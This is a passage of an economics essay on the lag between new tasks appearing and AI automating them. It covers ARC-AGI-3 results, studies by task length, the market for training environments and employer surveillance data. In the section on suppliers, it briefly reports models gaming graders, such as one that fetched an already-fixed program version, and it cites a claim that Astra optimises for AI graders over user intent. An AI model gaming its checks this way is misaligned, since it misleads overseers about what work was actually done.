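On the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public who were playing each game for the first time, without a notepad. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. For closed games of this kind, it is now wrong to assume that AI needs a thousand examples where a person needs five, though that was a reasonable assumption in the GPT-4 period.

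The third premise also requires the AI to cost no more than a person, and Astra cost far more. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, which comes to less than $18 a game. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800. To match the human price, it would have had to cover more than a thousand games, and the test has far fewer. Prices do fall, though, and Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about ten weeks earlier.

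### How far one test carries over to the next

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in October and 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of Sol's gap came from a test setup that did not preserve its memory, but the model was still far weaker at the games when its memory was restored. People who are good at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle are usually good at another, and this was much less true of AI until the autumn of 2026.

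Every model initially failed at ARC-AGI-3, a new kind of problem, but one had mastered it in less than six months. This is one of the few cases where the dates are known both for a new task's appearance and for a model mastering it, so it gives something like an automation lag. That lag is probably shorter than for an ordinary job, because the test had an automatic score and a large prize, and every leading developer wanted to be first.

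Developers might also have closed the gap by having their models practise on many similar games, which would show fast training rather than learning on the spot. *ARC Prize 2025* had concluded that AI reasoning was still limited by what a model already knew. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but complains that outsiders know little about how it works. Without that information, they cannot tell whether it practised on similar games or learned on the spot. The difference matters little for the weak version of the argument, that the lag gets shorter, because a developer who can train a model on a new kind of problem within months can also automate the task within months. The strong version, however, requires the model to learn on the spot.

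### Learning after release

A released model's weights usually stay fixed, so spending a week in an accounts department doesn't change the model itself. Much of the 2026 research on this problem keeps the weights fixed and stores what the model learns elsewhere.

When Astra played on the standard setup, it chose which notes to carry forward. It used a shorthand it had invented to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps of a plan remained. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. When it faced a maze full of guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for fighting and one to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

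Zeng and colleagues built a harness around this idea. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With models that had scored poorly on the standard setup, they reached about 99 per cent on the public games without changing the models' weights. However, they used a stronger model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified the score. The general result still agrees with OpenAI's finding that much of the models' apparent inability to learn came from being unable to remember.

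Other teams in the 2026 competition did adapt their systems to each puzzle during the test. In the winning paper, Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

Notes and programs are as easy to copy as trained weights. If one copy of a model works out how to write a good heatwave plan, it can share its notes with a thousand other copies the same afternoon.

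It is less clear how well this works over months. A model has to decide what to write down before it knows what will be useful. After six months in the city's housing office, an employee remembers that one landlord ignores letters but answers the phone, though nobody asked her to note it. The games are short and leave out almost nothing that matters, so they do not test this kind of memory.

In a case a little closer to ordinary life, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel, and people had written a great deal about the first one. Many new jobs resemble old ones about as closely as the sequel resembles the original.

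### Does AI improve at everything at once?

Whether workers who lose tasks to AI can move to safe ones depends partly on the pattern of AI progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) investigates two possible patterns. In a crashing wave, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. Each new model raises that length, so people can keep doing longer tasks until a new model is suddenly able to do them. In a rising tide, AI is fairly good at both short and long tasks, and each new model is a little better at all of them.

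Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found something like a crashing wave in software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues took 6,648 tasks from the occupational database O\*NET and wrote 12,078 examples of them. They used 41 models to attempt the examples and collected more than 60,000 ratings from people who had done that kind of work. The raters scored answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

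Across all the models, 60 per cent of the answers scored 7 or higher. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were superior. The length of the task made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve that gives a success rate of about 68 per cent for a task that takes a person ten minutes and 55 per cent for one that takes about seventeen hours. Newer models succeeded more often than older ones, by roughly the same amount at every task length.

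Between the spring of 2024 and the summer of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60 to 70 per cent. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continues, AI will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, since compute and algorithms may not keep improving at the same pace.

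The results suggest that taking on longer or more complicated office work would do little to protect workers from automation. Changing fields would not help much either, as AI's success rates ranged only from 50 per cent in legal work to 69 per cent in the written tasks of installation, maintenance and repair. However, gradual improvement gives workers more warning than a jump from poor to excellent in one release would. A worker who sees AI do her job acceptably half the time has some years to plan.

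The researchers first had GPT-4 screen the O\*NET tasks and kept only those where it estimated that a language model would save at least 10 per cent of the time. This removed purely physical work and other tasks GPT-4 rated unsuitable. The study therefore supports the claim that few text tasks are safe from automation, but it cannot show that no tasks of any kind are safe.

Mertens and colleagues do not test new tasks directly. They order tasks by length, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's model orders them by age, and every task they list was established enough for O\*NET to describe it and for experienced workers to judge it. Still, the narrow range of results across fields suggests that models may not need many examples to do well. Far more has appeared on the internet about some occupations than about others, so if models did well only where they had seen many examples, results should differ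 more between fields than they do.

### Checking a proof and judging a plan

The clearest cases of AI doing what no person had done before come from mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

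A great advantage of proofs is that people can check them, and often computers can too. If an AI solves a certain problem once in every thousand attempts, a developer with an automatic checker can run 10,000 attempts and be almost certain of finding at least one correct proof. Without the checker, she would have about ten correct answers among the 10,000 and no way of telling which they were. The checker also makes graded practice possible, because it reliably marks every attempt.

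These were new problems, but proving theorems is an old task, and mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof. By contrast, writing the city's heatwave plan takes no great ingenuity, but people have not yet agreed on what a good plan looks like.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own daily work, and staff graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most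 important findings.

They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could slow the learning of new tasks in particular. When no automatic score exists, developers would like one AI to grade another's practice, but that works badly if the grader cannot recognise better work.

"TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this kind of recognition alone by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. If the model's score means 55 correct answers out of 92, someone tossing a coin would do as well about one time in 25, so the model probably had some judgement but not much. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...", reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance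 and one below it. Between August and November, by contrast, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 30 per cent to 100 per cent. TASTE's 92 pairs are a small sample, though, and the figure for people suggests that experts disagree about roughly one pair in four.

Training on a poor grading scheme can also do harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

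The division between checkable and judged work does not fully explain where AI does well. Programs come with tests much as proofs come with checkers, yet Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing Fable 5.1 at software. The gap was small, 164 to 167 on Epoch's scale, but developers' choices about what to train on evidently matter too.

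The time a firm saves also depends on how long AI's work takes to check. Suppose a person takes an hour to write the heatwave plan, and AI gets it right 70 per cent of the time. If a manager can check a draft in 10 minutes and rewrites the bad ones, each plan takes 28 minutes of human time on average. If she needs 50 minutes to check it, because she has to think through the whole building herself, each plan takes 68 minutes and the firm is better off without AI. Even if AI got 95 per cent of the plans right, the firm would save only 7 minutes per plan. New tasks are often slow to check, because nobody has yet learned which mistakes are common.

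### From tests to paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as the paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, they reported that the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the model can handle tasks that AI could not do before. Fable 5.2 also controls robots better than earlier models did, even on tasks Anthropic never trained it for, and it beat most purpose-built systems on a simulated two-armed robot.

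Still, a model that scored at least 79 per cent on games with unfamiliar rules failed on more than half of ordinary freelance projects. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. ARC Prize says its own scores might mislead because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real work is more complex and open-ended. Marcus expected this unevenness when Astra came out, with the best results where answers are easy to verify and many problems elsewhere. ARC Prize plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to measure whether models can come up with new ideas rather than discover hidden rules.

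The puzzle results probably carry over well to new tasks that resemble the games, such as setting up a newly released program, where the worker sits at a computer and finds out at once whether something worked. A model that learns strange games in fewer moves than a person should learn the program quickly too, and for such tasks the lag may already depend mostly on cost and on how soon firms adopt the system. The results carry over much less well to tasks where the outcome takes months to appear or depends on other people's opinions. The evidence from Epoch and TASTE is more relevant to those tasks, and it favours people for now.

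A task can move from one group to the other. Hassan and colleagues found that as technologies become standardised, workers without degrees take over jobs that once needed graduates. This standardisation would also make a task easier to teach to a machine. In the first summer after the city's rule, a few experienced people would write the plans, argue about them and see which buildings coped. By the second or third summer, the city might publish a template and a scoring guide to spare its inspectors the arguments, and a developer could turn the guide into a training environment.

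## The market for training data: whether firms would teach AI new tasks

A developer with a template and a scoring guide from the city could build a training environment for heatwave plans, but might decide not to because few people write such plans. Premise 4 of the argument is that firms gain by supplying data or practice soon after a task appears. Firms already buy and sell both, and the prices give a rough idea of which tasks are worth teaching.

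### What AI developers buy

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers how the market for training data works. A supplier usually sells an environment together with its tasks. The environment might be a working copy of Excel, Airbnb, or the Bloomberg terminal that bankers use to look up financial data. Each task has an instruction, such as building a table of revenue by region from raw figures, and a grader that marks the result. The grader is either an ordinary program or a second AI model that follows a written marking scheme. The same copy of Excel can be used for hundreds of tasks.

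Suppliers find it hard to make many tasks without lowering their quality. Models tend to exploit ways to earn marks without doing the work. One model, asked to repair a program, looked up a later version in which people had already fixed the fault. Tasks must also be of suitable difficulty. The training compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Buyers tend to want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and they may drop a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. If the model never succeeds, the buyer cannot tell whether the task is hard or impossible unless a person has solved it. A person therefore usually has to learn a new task before a developer can buy training tasks for it.

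The best-known supplier, Mercor, pays lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks and mark answers. Its rival Surge AI has more than a million people signed up and has never taken outside investment, according to Contrary Research. Mechanize specialises in training environments for software engineering, and says its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments. Some of them hire overseas developers to copy the screens of sites such as DoorDash, so that models can practise ordering food. AI laboratories also build their own environments, partly to avoid paying the supplier's margin and partly to hide what they are training on.

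### Prices and budgets

Barber and Denain collected these prices around the start of 2026. The website price comes from SemiAnalysis and the computing cost from Mechanize.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex program such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |
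| Computing needed to train on one task | about $2,400 |

Laboratories pay for expensive tasks partly because the computing used to train on them is also expensive. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a choice between a few tasks that engineers make by hand and many that software generates, which are narrower and teach less. If training on a task takes $2,400 of computing, a laboratory that saves $1,000 by choosing a poor task may waste more than that in computing.

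Estimates of total spending vary widely. The technology news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and forecasts that total spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach only $450 million. But Wing VC's estimate leaves out other kinds of supplier, and Anthropic may not spend as much as it discussed, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

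Mercor, a supplier of training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting on the company's financial documents. That was 70 per cent more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds to its experts. Innodata, a smaller supplier listed on the stock exchange, had revenue of $92.1 million in the second quarter, according to *Innodata Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Kearing, 2026). That was 58 per cent more than a year earlier but only 2 per cent more than in the previous quarter.

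All this is still small next to the cost of computing, since Barber and Denain put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion. It is also small next to the economy. Pathless Path's *Will you train the models for pay?* (2026), an essay by a former management consultant, reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Mercor's experts logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to some 4,800 full-time workers, and that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to making tasks and environments.

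At $2,000 a task, a budget of $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, or about 600 for each of the roughly 800 occupations in the United States. But no laboratory spreads its money that evenly. Mathematics and coding came first, and the growth is now in office routines such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. A task that appeared last month is usually neither, because few people do it and there is no agreed way to grade it.

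The same bias may affect established professions. The Pathless Path essay examines a sample task from Mercor's consulting test that involves reading market shares off a chart and calculating revenue. The essay describes this as a good task for AI, but one that junior consultants do. Senior consultants spend their time coaching executives and finding new ways to look at a problem, and it would be much harder to write a grader for that work.

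### Paying once for the lesson

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, makes the economic case for this trade in *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (2025). He compares filing a tax return with teaching an AI to file tax returns. People and businesses pay for tax filing millions of times over, but a developer pays to teach the AI once and can then apply the knowledge as often as it likes. Teaching a task is therefore a fixed cost, while doing it is a variable cost.

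A fixed cost is worth paying only if there is enough work to spread it over. As an illustration, suppose a firm pays $300,000 for a copy of an office program and $2,000 for each of 850 tasks, for a total of $2 million. These prices are in line with those above. Suppose also that an AI trained in this environment saves $50 on every hour of work it takes over.

- If the task fills 50,000 hours a year across all the firms that need it, the AI saves $2.5 million a year and the environment pays for itself in 0.8 years.
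- If a new task fills 500 hours a year, the AI saves $25,000 a year and the environment pays for itself in 80 years. Nobody would build it.
- If a more general system needs only $5,000 of teaching, the same small task pays back in 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

At current prices $5,000 buys between two and 25 practice tasks, so the third case requires a model that learns from very few examples.

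Because new tasks start small, the automation lag depends on how much task-specific data AI still needs. If the developer wants to recover its $2 million within two years, it will wait until the task takes up 20,000 hours of work a year. A task that starts at 500 hours and doubles every year takes a little over five years to reach that size, even if the AI could have learned it on the first day. If it grows tenfold every year instead, it takes about 19 months. If teaching the AI costs only $5,000, the threshold is 50 hours a year, which the task exceeds from the start, so the developer doesn't need to wait.

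Five years is less protection than it sounds, because 20,000 hours is only about ten people working full time. Any occupation large enough for the Census Bureau to notice is far larger. The 246,000 data scientists working in the United States in 2024 put in roughly 490 million hours a year. If a single task took up 1 per cent of their time, automating it at a saving of $50 an hour would repay $2 million in three days. For any task that thousands of people do in the same way, the price of an environment would not stop firms from automating it.

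The price matters much more when every firm does the task differently. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that an AI agent needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. If a hundred hospitals each spend 500 hours a year on a new way of scheduling operations, the total is 50,000 hours, but a developer may have to pay for part of the teaching a hundred times. Foody suggests that a company can start from a capable open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and train it further with a fraction of the resources that a leading laboratory needs. Mercor is betting on this market and expects AI start-ups and large companies to bring it more revenue than model developers by 2028.

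The example also assumes that whoever pays for the lesson collects the whole saving. Competition among developers would push the price down and leave much of the saving with customers. If the developer could charge for only a fifth of the saving, the large task would take 4 years to pay back instead of 0.8, and the small one with cheap teaching would take a year. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion of economic growth says innovators may need a patent or a trade secret, which gives them a temporary monopoly, to justify the cost of developing something. The premium for exclusive environments fits this, since a laboratory that pays four or five times the ordinary price is paying to keep the lesson from its rivals.

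It is harder to say whether AI is moving towards the $2 million case or the $5,000 case. Mercor's growth shows that developers still gain from buying expert work in 2026, which they would have no reason to buy if models could learn every task as they worked. But developers also buy environments to make models better in general. If Erdil and colleagues are right that varied practice will eventually produce models that learn on the job, heavy spending now will make each later task cheaper to teach. The 2026 results on unfamiliar games suggest that new tasks can be taught cheaply, but only if they give quick, clear feedback.

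### The cost of running the AI

The saving of $50 an hour in the example is what remains after the firm pays for computing and for people to check the work. If the person costs $70 an hour and the AI costs $20, the environment for the large task pays for itself in 0.8 years. If the AI costs $65 an hour, the saving falls to $5 an hour and payback takes 8 years.

The best-known study of such costs is *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Maja Svanberg and co-authors. It is the source of the computer-vision estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite, in which people stay cheaper for decades even if the cost halves every year. Ten years of halving divides a cost by about 1,000, and twenty years by about a million, so the estimate can hold only for tasks where the machine starts out far more expensive than the work it replaces. For example, if a $2 million vision system saved one shop an hour a month,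 worth $600 a year, its cost would have to fall by a factor of almost 1,700 to pay back in two years, which would take nearly eleven years of halving.

A language model spreads its training cost over far more users, but the cost of running it does not fall per user as the number of users grows. Epoch AI explains in a more recent analysis that harder tasks often need more steps, so the model has to produce longer output each time. AI may therefore be capable of a task well before it is the cheaper choice, though the cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast. If a model needs $280 of computing for work that a person does for $70, and that price halves every year, the model matches the person's cost after two years and costs half as much after three. The delay could last decades for vision systems at small workplaces, but for office work it may add only a year or two to the lag.

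Thompson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people. By November 2026, at least one firm was spending heavily on AI. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI as on its employees' salaries, and that this pays for itself by making the staff better at their jobs. The ratio somewhat overstates Mercor's spending on AI relative to labor, since the experts who receive two thirds of its revenue are contractors and presumably do not count as employees. Foody is also describing AI that helps the staff, rather than AI that does their work for less money.

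### A hundred people trying to make a model fail

Foody gives some evidence on how long people remain useful for teaching AI. On one Mercor project, 100 people looked for mistakes that a leading AI agent made while using a software tool, and wrote marking schemes for them. At first all 100 could easily make the agent fail, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and lengthened the tasks so that each would take a person more than ten hours, and all 100 could again make it fail.

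Foody concludes that people will go on teaching AI for as long as they can do things that it cannot. The story supports both sides of the argument. Within six months, four out of five people had nothing left to teach the model about the original work, which is a short lag by historical standards, but there was harder work to move to. Those longer tasks were not new to the economy. Mercor chose them because the model was bad at them, and the story ends before showing how many of the 100 were still useful six months after that.

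It is also one anecdote from a company that sells this work, and Foody doesn't name the model or the tool or give any failure rates. The rates matter because someone who gets 20 tries at a model that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of finding a mistake, so people may still be able to make a model fail long after it has become good enough to use. The result seems at odds with Mertens and colleagues' finding that AI's success rate falls only slowly as office tasks get longer. The difference may arise because Mercor's longer tasks also involved more tools and its experts were trying to make the model fail.

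Foody has said that he would not be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years. That forecast is in tension with the teach-once argument. If a developer pays only once to teach each task, a large permanent workforce of teachers would need a constant supply of tasks that AI has not learned, larger than today's several thousand full-time teachers can handle.

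### Why a firm might keep its methods to itself

A firm that has worked out a better way of doing something has good reason not to sell a recording of it, because if a laboratory trains a general model on the recording, every competitor can pay to use that model. Foody writes that Mercor's work for laboratories and its work for companies draw on the same experts and methods, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". This might reassure investors more than clients, who could worry about their own methods reaching competitors. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also looking for customers among Chinese model developers.

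But a method stays secret only while every firm that knows it refuses to sell it. Suppose ten insurers have learned to handle a new kind of claim, and each makes an extra $1 million a year because nobody else can. A laboratory offers $3 million for recordings of the work. Each insurer would do better if none of them sold, but each also knows that if another accepts, it will lose both its advantage and the payment. The more firms know a method, the more likely it is that one of them sells. Secrecy therefore protects a new task best when only one or two firms understand it, and less as the task spreads. In those early years the task is also too small to justify the high fixed cost of teaching it to AI, so secrecy and fixed costs mostly delay automation during the same period.

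A firm can escape the dilemma by training a private model on its own data, a service Mercor now offers. The firm can then automate the task and keep its advantage. Secrecy would slow the spread of the automated method to other firms, but it would not delay automation for workers at the firm that invented it.

Software companies face a similar choice about their products. Barber and Denain list several that have cooperated with AI companies, such as Shopify and Stripe, which have worked with OpenAI on shopping, and Benchling, which has worked with Anthropic on biology. Amazon instead sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. An AI lab can copy the look of a site without permission, but a researcher at one lab complained that many such copies are full of faults and useless for training.

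Data can also leak by accident. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor because of a security breach in March 2026. Mercor's revenue still rose by 70 per cent over the same half-year, so the breach evidently did not deter other buyers.

### Employers that record their staff

An employer does not need a data supplier if it can record its own employees at work. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots, to train AI models. HR Grapevine (2026) reports that an internal memo told them they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. A spokesperson said Meta would not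 use the data to assess performance, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026).

Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees could not opt out and that more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In June, possibly in response to the petition, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It suspended the programme only after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. The programme remained suspended in September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

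Meta's programme covered only staff in the United States, where the law would not have stopped it. US federal law sets essentially no limit on workplace surveillance, as the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa pointed out in a comment reported by Aesop Academy (2026). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter, requiring employers to have a lawful basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than they need.

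Many employers already have most of the equipment. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that thousands of them track workers with software that spread during the pandemic. Researchers at three American universities found that some of the most common programs passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside companies without clear disclosure. Names and addresses would not help an AI learn a job, but the finding suggests that many workers would not know if recordings of their work were shared too.

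Manual workers have begun to supply data too. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes requests for Indian factory workers to wear small cameras at work so that robots can eventually learn from the footage. *Indian Factory Workers Wear GoPros to Train AI Robots* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes similar recordings of household tasks and growing concern about consent.

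The tasks in these cases are old. Meta wanted its models to learn to choose from drop-down menus and use keyboard shortcuts. But a firm that records everything also records new tasks, starting with the first person who does one. The examples then cost almost nothing extra, and the developer can collect them before the task reaches 20,000 hours. Someone still has to separate the good work from the bad. Even so, routine recording would shorten the lag for small new tasks more than a larger budget for environments would.

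Workers who wanted to prevent this would face the same problem as the ten insurers. Suppose 1,000 people have learned a new task that pays each of them an extra $6,000 a year. Together they could lose $6 million a year if AI learns it. A developer that needs good examples from only 20 of them can offer $10,000 each, for a total of $200,000. Anyone who refuses gives up the $10,000 and loses the $6,000 a year anyway, unless at least 980 others also refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a right over recorded expertise, which would help these workers much more if they could exercise it together, as a union does, than if each could only sell it alone.

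## Workplace evidence: tasks AI has added and removed so far

Economists have used payroll records and surveys of businesses and workers to study what happened after firms adopted AI. Most of these studies cover 2023 to early 2026, when models were weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026.

### What American businesses told the Census Bureau

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys a group of American businesses about their sales, staff and plans. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the survey included extra questions about AI (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly one in ten of those approached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of staff.

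In the survey answers quoted most often, 44 per cent of firms using AI said it supplemented work an employee already did, 10 per cent said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent said it introduced a task no one had been doing. The economist Alex Tabarrok published this summary, and Noah Smith quotes it on his blog, Noahpinion. Smith concludes that the new tasks are "probably matching or even slightly exceeding" the ones AI has replaced, and he treats the new tasks as work for people.

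In the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), firms could report that they had used AI to "introduce a new task not previously done by an employee". The question doesn't specify who does the new task, so a positive answer doesn't show that people gained work. For example, a hotel chain would tick the box if it had AI read every online review of its rivals, which nobody had time to do before. A firm whose staff now spend an hour a day correcting AI translations would tick it too. Only the second firm has new work for people. In the first, AI did the task from the first day, so the automation lag was zero.

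The option seems more likely to mean new tasks that AI does itself, because it appears next to "perform a task previously done by an employee", where AI clearly does the task. An earlier draft was clearer. The Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), a script for testing the questions on a few businesses, includes a question about whether the firm had created "new tasks for employees" because of AI. The Bureau dropped "for employees" from the survey it sent to firms. The 11 per cent therefore includes both new human work and tasks that went straight to machines, in unknown proportions, so it can't show that AI creates as much work for people as it removes.

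The figures also count firms rather than tasks, so a bank that handed fifty tasks to AI and a florist that added one would cancel out. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent said the number was small, but the Bureau did not ask firms how many tasks they had added. Since only 18 per cent of firms use AI, the 10 and 11 per cent of AI users each come to about 2 per cent of all businesses.

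Bonney and colleagues themselves report much higher figures for supplementing work, with 91 per cent of firms using AI to augment tasks and 66 per cent using it only for that. The two sets of figures are consistent if Bonney and colleagues left out firms that ticked "none of the above". In that case, about 48 per cent of AI-using firms reported some effect on tasks.

Few firms reported an effect on jobs. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 2 per cent of firms had AI-related employment decreases, and Smith notes that increases were more common. But firms that used AI in more parts of the business, and invested more in it, were more likely to report a decrease. This is a correlation, and a firm that was already cutting costs might both adopt more AI and cut jobs. Still, 57 per cent of AI-using firms had AI in three or fewer parts of the business, so the 2 per cent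 figure may be low partly because most of them had made limited use of it.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, found that 27 per cent of AI-using firms in an earlier round of the survey had replaced worker tasks, compared with 10 per cent in the later round. The drop isn't evidence that AI now replaces fewer tasks, because the Bureau has since reworded its questions and counts a wider range of firms as AI users, including many that use it lightly.

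### New tasks for Danish workers

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as accounting, software development and customer support. Because the researchers asked the workers themselves, it is clear who does the new tasks. They then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

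Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 per cent of these workers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings and hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and workplaces that did not. The changes were roughly the same at both in every occupation, which suggests that chatbots had little or no effect on either. The margin of error was small enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent (FlowingData, 2025).

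In their March 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report that most employers in these occupations had by then introduced chatbots in some form and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. The effects on earnings and hours were still close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, though this time they could rule out only effects larger than 2 per cent. Some workers who adopted chatbots had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

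Humlum and Vestergaard report that the new tasks involved generating content, overseeing AI and fitting it into existing work. Recorded hours did not change, so people presumably did these tasks in time they used to spend on others. It is hard to know how long such work will last. A clerk who spends six minutes checking each of 40 AI-written letters has four hours of new work a day. Once her employer trusts the model enough to have her check only one letter in ten, she has 24 minutes, though she would still report the new task in a survey.

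### Firms that spend heavily on AI

The Danish study ends before AI could do much without supervision. A newer American study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), follows 21,559 firms up to February 2026. It matches Ramp's data on companies' card payments and bills with employment records that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. Two of the authors work for Ramp and the other for Revelio Labs. The study counts a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

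The comparison group for adopters is firms that had not yet started spending but later spent at a similar level. Heavy spenders are the top third of adopters by spending per employee.

| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on employment | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
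| Effect on entry-level employment | – | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

*Effects are averages over the first 24 months after adoption.*

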